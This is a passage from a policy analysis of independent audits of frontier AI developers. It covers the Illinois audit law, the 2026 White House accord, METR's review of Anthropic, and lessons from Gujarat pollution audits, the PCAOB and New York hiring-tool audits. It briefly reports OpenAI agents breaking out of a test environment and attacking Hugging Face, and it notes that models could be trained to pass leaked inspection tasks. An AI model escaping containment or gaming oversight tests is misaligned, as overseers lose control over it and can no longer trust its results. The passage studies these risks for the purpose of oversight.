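The Illinois audit requirement could also end before anyone conducts an audit. Levi and colleagues note that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. Congress could override the Illinois law with a federal one, and a court could strike it down if it conflicted with federal law or the Constitution, but the president cannot repeal it by executive order.

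MLex (2026) reported in September that Newsom and major AI companies were urging Congress to set national rules even as California adopted its audit laws, but that federal legislation had stalled. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that, in the meantime, the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. This is less true of audits, which only Illinois requires.

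The Illinois Act allows the state to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent requirements, which developers can then choose to comply with instead. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal requirements violates the Illinois Act.

The federal rules would have to require independent audits to qualify, so the voluntary government review of new models that President Trump established in June 2026 is unlikely to be enough. If Congress overrode the state laws before January 2028 without requiring audits itself, developers would never have to undergo the audits that Illinois legislators approved almost unanimously.

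## Audits the companies arrange: the White House accord and METR at Anthropic

Until the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, outside auditors can examine an American frontier developer mainly because the developer lets them in. In autumn 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. One of the six, Anthropic, was already giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, unusually deep access to its research. The six companies' promise includes very little detail about what an audit should involve. METR's evaluation was far more serious, and METR publicly contradicted the company, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version.

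### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, after their chief executives had met President Trump. Its four points, as Duball describes them, commit each company in outline to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models
- give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't
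- have outsiders assess its models and controls
- have an independent committee of its board review internal reports on those controls.

The second point depends on managers listening to their staff. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in the same week that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The accord has no enforcer. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that day that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles", while Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". It is hard to see how they could, because Google has no normal way to see Meta's test records, and a company that accused a rival of cutting corners would invite the same accusation in return.

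A company that breaks its promise could still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers, which California is using against OpenAI. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors. It would also be hard to prove that such a general promise was false.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the White House published some, which Stan lists:

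| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

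These commitments set no qualifications for the auditor, do not require anyone to publish a report and give no date by which the audit must be finished. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model, even if the consultancy only read the safety team's procedures and sent the board a private letter in 2028.

The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. This is sensible because auditors need time to learn how a company works, but it also means each company will write its standards knowing who will check them. Nobody outside the company has to approve the standards.

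Voluntary audits have the advantage of speed. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois gave developers well over a year. If even two or three of the companies commission thorough audits and publish them, the first Illinois auditors will have examples to follow.

### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The White House had tried this before, in July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

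In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

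The scoring rewards disclosure, so a company that scored zero could still have had excellent security for its weights. Companies have good reasons not to publish detailed accounts of their defences. A high score is equally limited as evidence of security. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and a year later its agents broke out of a test environment.

An auditor could read the access logs and try to steal the weights, which would settle questions the graders could not. The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for every signatory to hire an auditor. But unless the companies publish the results, anyone who repeats the study in 2028 will again have only press releases and model documentation to grade.

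### Four levels of assurance

"Hire an external auditor" could mean anything from a week of reading documents to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues designed a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to distinguish between such audits.

At the first level, an auditor examines only particular systems, for a limited time. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, examines more of the organisation and relies less on the company's own statements. At the upper levels, auditing moves from visits towards continuous verification.

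If a company claims that it tested the final version of a model for ten days, a first-level auditor might read the test report and interview the people who wrote it. A second-level auditor could ask for the underlying logs and compare them with other internal records. Neither would necessarily catch forged logs or a hidden second version of the model. To do that, an auditor would need continuous, independent evidence of what was running on the company's computers, which is roughly what the fourth level requires.

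Leading developers could reach the second level with existing methods if they were more open, but the third and fourth need tools that do not exist yet. None of the accord's signatories has to reach any particular level. Requiring them to name the level in a published summary would take very little effort and would stop a company from presenting a brief document review as a full audit.

### METR inside Anthropic

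METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could become dangerous. It had reviewed Anthropic's work before it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own tests. After the review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

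The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, covered another section of the company's August risk report and was based only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would never have learned of it.

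METR's study of AI research at Anthropic went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal figures on computing power, staffing and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself, nor did it ask to.

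METR's review probably belongs around the second assurance level. METR saw far more than a company normally shows outsiders, but most of it was records Anthropic had produced, and METR could not rule out that something was missing. Its aim was also more to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work than to check a list of requirements. The speedup matters for Anthropic's safety code because the company's policy sets a threshold for it.

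### About twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those with gradable answers), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

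Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Brinsa explains, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason, Bot Mutiny reports, is that the older scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

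METR also tried to work out the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. That was reasonable, because a researcher who writes code in minutes may still wait weeks for a training run.

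Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take the bottleneck finding largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

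### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether important findings depended on the missing information. METR used this right at the top of the page, telling readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

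According to METR, Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help rival companies speed up their own AI work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and argued that the details were commercially sensitive (Brinsa).

This argument differs from the one for withholding instructions for a weapon. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing ways to speed it up is hazardous, and Anthropic has a fair case for keeping them private. But the same secrecy protects the company's lead over its competitors. An outsider can't tell how much of the missing material was withheld for safety and how much to protect that lead.

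Only someone who had read the full text could judge this. Under Anthropic's own June proposal, evaluators would have published that judgement. In November, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. That would give the evidence to people with legal power and no stake in a rival laboratory, though they would have to keep it confidential.

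### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most pointed finding was that Anthropic had expressed more certainty in its public August risk report than in the private version, which METR had read. The public report said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

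Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader would probably have assumed 1.5 or less. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and judged that the public report had understated the speed-up.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further, writing that the company appeared to have crossed it.

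Even with all the evidence, two honest readers could disagree about whether the company has crossed this threshold. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, which is short of double. The answer depends on whether the threshold counts the whole increase or only AI's share, and on estimates with very wide margins of error. A threshold like this is much harder to audit than a promise of ten days' testing.

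METR could expose the problem with the August wording only because it had seen both versions of the report. Even an expert could not have found it from the public version alone. This is probably the episode's best argument for private access, and the redactions did not remove it.

### Did the assessment change anything?

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. The order of events doesn't show that METR forced the admission.

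Anthropic had begun to shift before METR's assessment appeared. An amended prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, dates this warning to 2 November at the latest, three days before the assessment. Publication therefore cannot have caused the first warning. METR's private work might have, since its staff had been asking questions at the company since August and Anthropic must have read the assessment to redact it. Anthropic and METR could equally have been looking at the same rising figures.

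The conclusion in the second filing was based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

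METR's publication may still have affected the second filing. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, and "may imminently meet" would have looked awkward after a respected evaluator had written that Anthropic had plausibly already met the threshold. But Anthropic's lawyers may already have been planning the change, and only the company's internal correspondence could show which explanation is right.

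Announcing that a company has crossed its own line does not by itself restrict the company, so the determination would matter only if it also changed how Anthropic trains, uses or protects its models.

The evidence of changed conduct is somewhat better at OpenAI, which made changes after outside testers found gaps in its internal monitoring.

### Who is independent enough?

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also says that a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

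METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Several other developers have also given METR access and free use of their models. This access is useful to an organisation that tests models, and a developer could withdraw it. Experiments on auditor pay in other industries suggest that payment matters, so refusing it removes a serious temptation, but METR still needs to be invited back.

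The sharpest challenge to METR's independence concerns its donors. In a social media post in September, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) alleged that METR would lose much of its support if Anthropic failed. According to Bass, the investor Dustin Moskovitz placed Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7 billion, in a foundation that supports many AI safety groups, including organisations that fund METR.

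Bass's figures are unverified, and his claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" conflicts with METR's statement that it took no payment. Even if he is right about the shares, METR's link to Anthropic would be indirect, through a donor and at least one other organisation. Still, even a weaker link would be a concern for a listed company's financial auditor, and it would be reasonable for METR to publish how much its funders' wealth depends on the companies it evaluates.

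METR's record seems to count against Bass. METR called the evidence in the February report inadequate and said the August report had understated the speed-up. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to say so a few days before the company updated its prospectus.

But Bass thinks warnings about powerful AI are good for Anthropic's business, so he doesn't predict that METR will call its models safe. On his theory, a finding that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before is excellent publicity, especially before a share sale. The same report can alarm someone worried about safety and attract an investor, so METR's willingness to publish it doesn't show whether Bass is right. The criticisms of Anthropic's evidence are more useful for judging his claim, since it is hard to see how the company gained from readers learning that it had miscounted a survey.

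Choosing a different kind of evaluator mostly replaces one conflict of interest with another. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, a large consultancy. Accenture has experience of inspecting big organisations, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for some 30,000 of its staff. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to avoid a harsh public report on Claude.

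Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic. It has a strong reason to care about containment after OpenAI's agents attacked it, but it also works in the same industry as the companies it would assess. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes). Repeatable tests would slightly reduce the independence problem, because a second evaluator could run them to check whether the first had been too lenient.

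A public evaluator would not need a developer's money or donors' goodwill, but it answers to superiors in government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre appears to be CAISI under a new name. A White House that had staked its reputation on a voluntary accord might not welcome a finding that a signatory had broken it.

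A company can limit some of these conflicts fairly easily. It can agree in advance not to veto a report, as Anthropic could have done with the October review, and it can promise access for several years so that the evaluator doesn't have to worry about being invited back. It can also let a second evaluator read the unredacted text. The accord requires none of these measures, so each of the six companies can decide for itself how much scrutiny to accept from its auditor.

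## Who pays and who inspects the auditor: Gujarat and financial audits

Illinois law and the White House accord both let developers choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Two older systems try to limit this conflict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers took the choice of auditor away from polluting factories and paid the auditors from a common fund. The United States lets listed companies hire their own financial auditors, but a board created by Congress inspects the auditors' work.

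### Auditors hired by the factory

Gujarat's High Court set up India's first system of outside environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

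The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors known for leniency got more work.

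### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half into a treatment group and left the others to hire auditors as usual. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
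- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The results were especially bad for airborne particles, with auditors reporting 7% of plants over the limit and the repeat readings showing 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where someone inventing a number would probably put it.

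The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard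 deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but it rarely did so to plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest audit. A frontier developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million might react the same way.

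### Why no single part gets the credit

The experiment tested all parts of the treatment together. The sample was too small to include groups of plants that received only random assignment or only repeat checks, so the 80% reduction can't be attributed to the central pool or any other part alone.

The parts also probably depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If the plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor gains from a reputation for leniency, which works against the repeat checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

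The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other parts, which offers some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

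Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Plants now pay a fixed fee, and software assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can pick a lenient one. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also requires random assignment in its national rules, but leaves audit fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

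### What changed after Enron

The American energy company Enron hid large debts from its investors and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work. Another Andersen client, the telecommunications company WorldCom, admitted to a major accounting fraud in 2002. Until then, American audit firms had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work.

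Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act banned audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required them to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years. It also made a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, responsible for hiring the auditor.

Congress made much smaller changes than Gujarat later tried. Audited companies still pay their auditors and can keep the same audit firm for decades. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of compulsory rotation of audit firms, but the Act did not require it.

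The main innovation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that works under the SEC. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review some of a firm's audits for cases where the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence.

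The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to object. The PCAOB then publishes its findings on individual audits, without naming the companies. It keeps criticisms of the firm's general quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, as it did with one firm's report in March 2026. A similar private period would suit AI audits quite well, since a developer could use a published weakness in an auditor's methods to deceive the auditor until it was fixed.

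The PCAOB can also fine or censure a firm, cancel its registration and bar individuals from audit work. For example, it fined KPMG's Colombian firm $4 million for failures that included widespread sharing of answers to internal training exams.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee. Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026) puts the year's budget at $362.1 million and the fee at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest. A company can't withhold its share if inspectors criticise its auditor. In this respect the PCAOB is funded much as Gujarat's auditors were, although American auditors are not.

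### How often inspectors find a bad audit

The four largest audit firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Brokerage audits were much worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

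The deficiency rate across all Big Four audits could be considerably lower than the 8% found in inspections, because inspectors choose many audits where the company or its accounts look risky, and usually examine only the difficult parts. The rate can also change from year to year because inspectors choose audits differently. A deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence to approve the company's accounts. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG.

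George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that a fall from 20% to 8% had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, partly because the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date.

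Kramer admits this is speculation. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have picked easier audits. The law keeps the draft findings and the firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. An overseer of AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many survived review, without revealing what the findings were.

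### KPMG gets the inspection list

PCAOB inspections had found a high rate of deficiencies in KPMG's audits, and the firm's leaders badly wanted to lower it. Senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. They had colleagues review and revise the records of some of those audits after KPMG had issued its opinions, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

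Two former PCAOB employees hired by KPMG made the firm's inspection cheating possible, and a third person involved was still working at the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). KPMG discovered the scheme in 2017 and later paid $50 million. The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an internal ethics tip line.

Six people were convicted of fraud, but by March 2024 none of the convictions still stood. Prosecutors had concluded that the inspection plans were not property under the fraud law they had used. A law creating an overseer for AI auditors could avoid this problem by making it a specific offence to leak or use the overseer's inspection plans.

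A similar leak could do more damage in AI, because a developer that learned which tasks an inspector would use could train its model to pass them. KPMG could only improve its records of work it had already done. The overseer would have to keep its tests secret and change them often. It would also need a waiting period before its inspectors could join an audit firm or a developer, which could be hard to maintain when so few people have the necessary skills.

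### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board took 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

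The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four. In June 2026 he announced plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). In August the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But it is still pursuing enforcement, and in November it created five specialist teams for investigations (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026).

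The compulsory fee protects the PCAOB from the companies that pay it, but not from the government. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its members, so a new administration can quickly weaken it. An AI overseer would face the same risk, particularly if its findings embarrassed companies that a president wanted to support. Congress could set the overseer's budget for several years at a time and allow its members to be removed only for misconduct, although a later Congress could undo both.

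### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, and the government would have the final say on its standards. California's planned registry will let the state remove auditors who break its rules, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections of their work, which are most of what the PCAOB does.

Inspecting an AI audit would be harder than inspecting a financial one. If a financial auditor approves a company's sales figures without checking that the sales took place, an inspector can point to the standard the auditor broke. An inspector who disagreed with an AI auditor about how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex is would have no such standard to point to, and could not easily show that the auditor had been careless.

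An overseer of AI auditors could start with simple checks of whether the auditor tested the version the company released, read the original logs instead of a summary, and disclosed every time it was denied access. The overseer could then tighten its standards as auditing methods improved.

The Gujarat repeat checks would also need some adaptation. The engineering colleges usually returned to a plant within a couple of weeks and measured the same pollutants in the same places. A second team could rerun an AI auditor's tests, provided the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model. But if Illinois's law leads to ten audits a year, checking 20% of them would mean checking two, leaving most auditors unchecked. Repeating a random part of every audit would be better.

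An overseer could also plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to do this, but thought that repeat checks were a good substitute when auditing pollution, which varies on its own. For AI, the overseer could ask a developer to weaken a safeguard on a test copy of a model without telling the auditor. This would measure the auditor's skill even where nobody knows how safe the real model is.

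### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop for an auditor with easier terms. For people moving between developers and auditors, they want waiting periods.

The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's system would be a compulsory levy on large developers, with the overseer choosing and paying the auditors. If ten developers each paid $4 million a year into a fund, the levy would be less than 1% of revenue even for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois and California. Illinois already charges developers a share of the state's costs, so a levy for audits would not be a big change.

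The small number of AI developers strengthens the case for a levy. A large accounting firm has hundreds of listed clients and can usually afford to lose one, but an AI auditor can't. Under a levy, a developer could not dismiss its auditor.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange. Only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some have ties to particular companies, as Accenture does to Anthropic. The overseer would have to exclude any auditor with ties to the company being audited, which might leave two or three to choose from. A new auditor would also spend months learning how the company works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year, and three years might be sensible for AI.

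A levy also wouldn't expose AI auditors to the same threat of lawsuits that financial auditors face. Investors who lose money after relying on false accounts can sue the company and sometimes its auditor, although they often have to prove more than carelessness. A person harmed by an AI model would usually find it much harder to show that a poor audit caused the harm. Accounting frauds tend to surface when a company runs out of money, whereas a weak safeguard against bioweapons could go unnoticed for years because nobody had tried to exploit it. An AI auditor could therefore do poor work for a long time without losing a lawsuit or damaging its reputation, so regular inspections matter even more than in finance.

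Creating an overseer or a levy would take legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good the audits are. Insurers are probably the most promising of these funders, because an insurer that relied on a lenient audit could have to pay for the damage.

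## Audit laws already in force: New York City and the EU

New York City began enforcing a law on audits of hiring software in July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. Under both laws the company chooses and pays its auditor, as it will in Illinois. The main difference is who decides which companies need an audit. A New York employer largely decides for itself, so outsiders can't tell how many employers are breaking the law. In the EU, the Commission lists the platforms that need one. All 19 on the first list published audits, but getting a platform to act on a bad audit has been much harder.

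### Who needs an audit in New York

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

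Suppose two banks rent the same program, which scores job applications from 0 to 100. One bank rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one, because it tells its recruiters to give the score less weight than work experience. An applicant can't see how the recruiters use the score and has no formal way to challenge the second bank's view that the law doesn't apply.

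The audit is fairly narrow. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio unless another anti-discrimination law forbids it.

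The employer must post a summary of the audit online, including its date, the source of the data and the ratios for each group. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors don't need official approval, but they can't have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor.

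Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One continuous violation could bring at most $547,500 a year, but the law is unclear about whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and searched for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

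The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool at all, or might give the tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. It might have sent its notice by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply. Or it might have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because no one can tell from the public evidence which employers broke the law and which ones it doesn't cover.

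Of the 26 employers that replied when asked directly, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but the replies did not settle the matter. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for a required audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Such a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, so the employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

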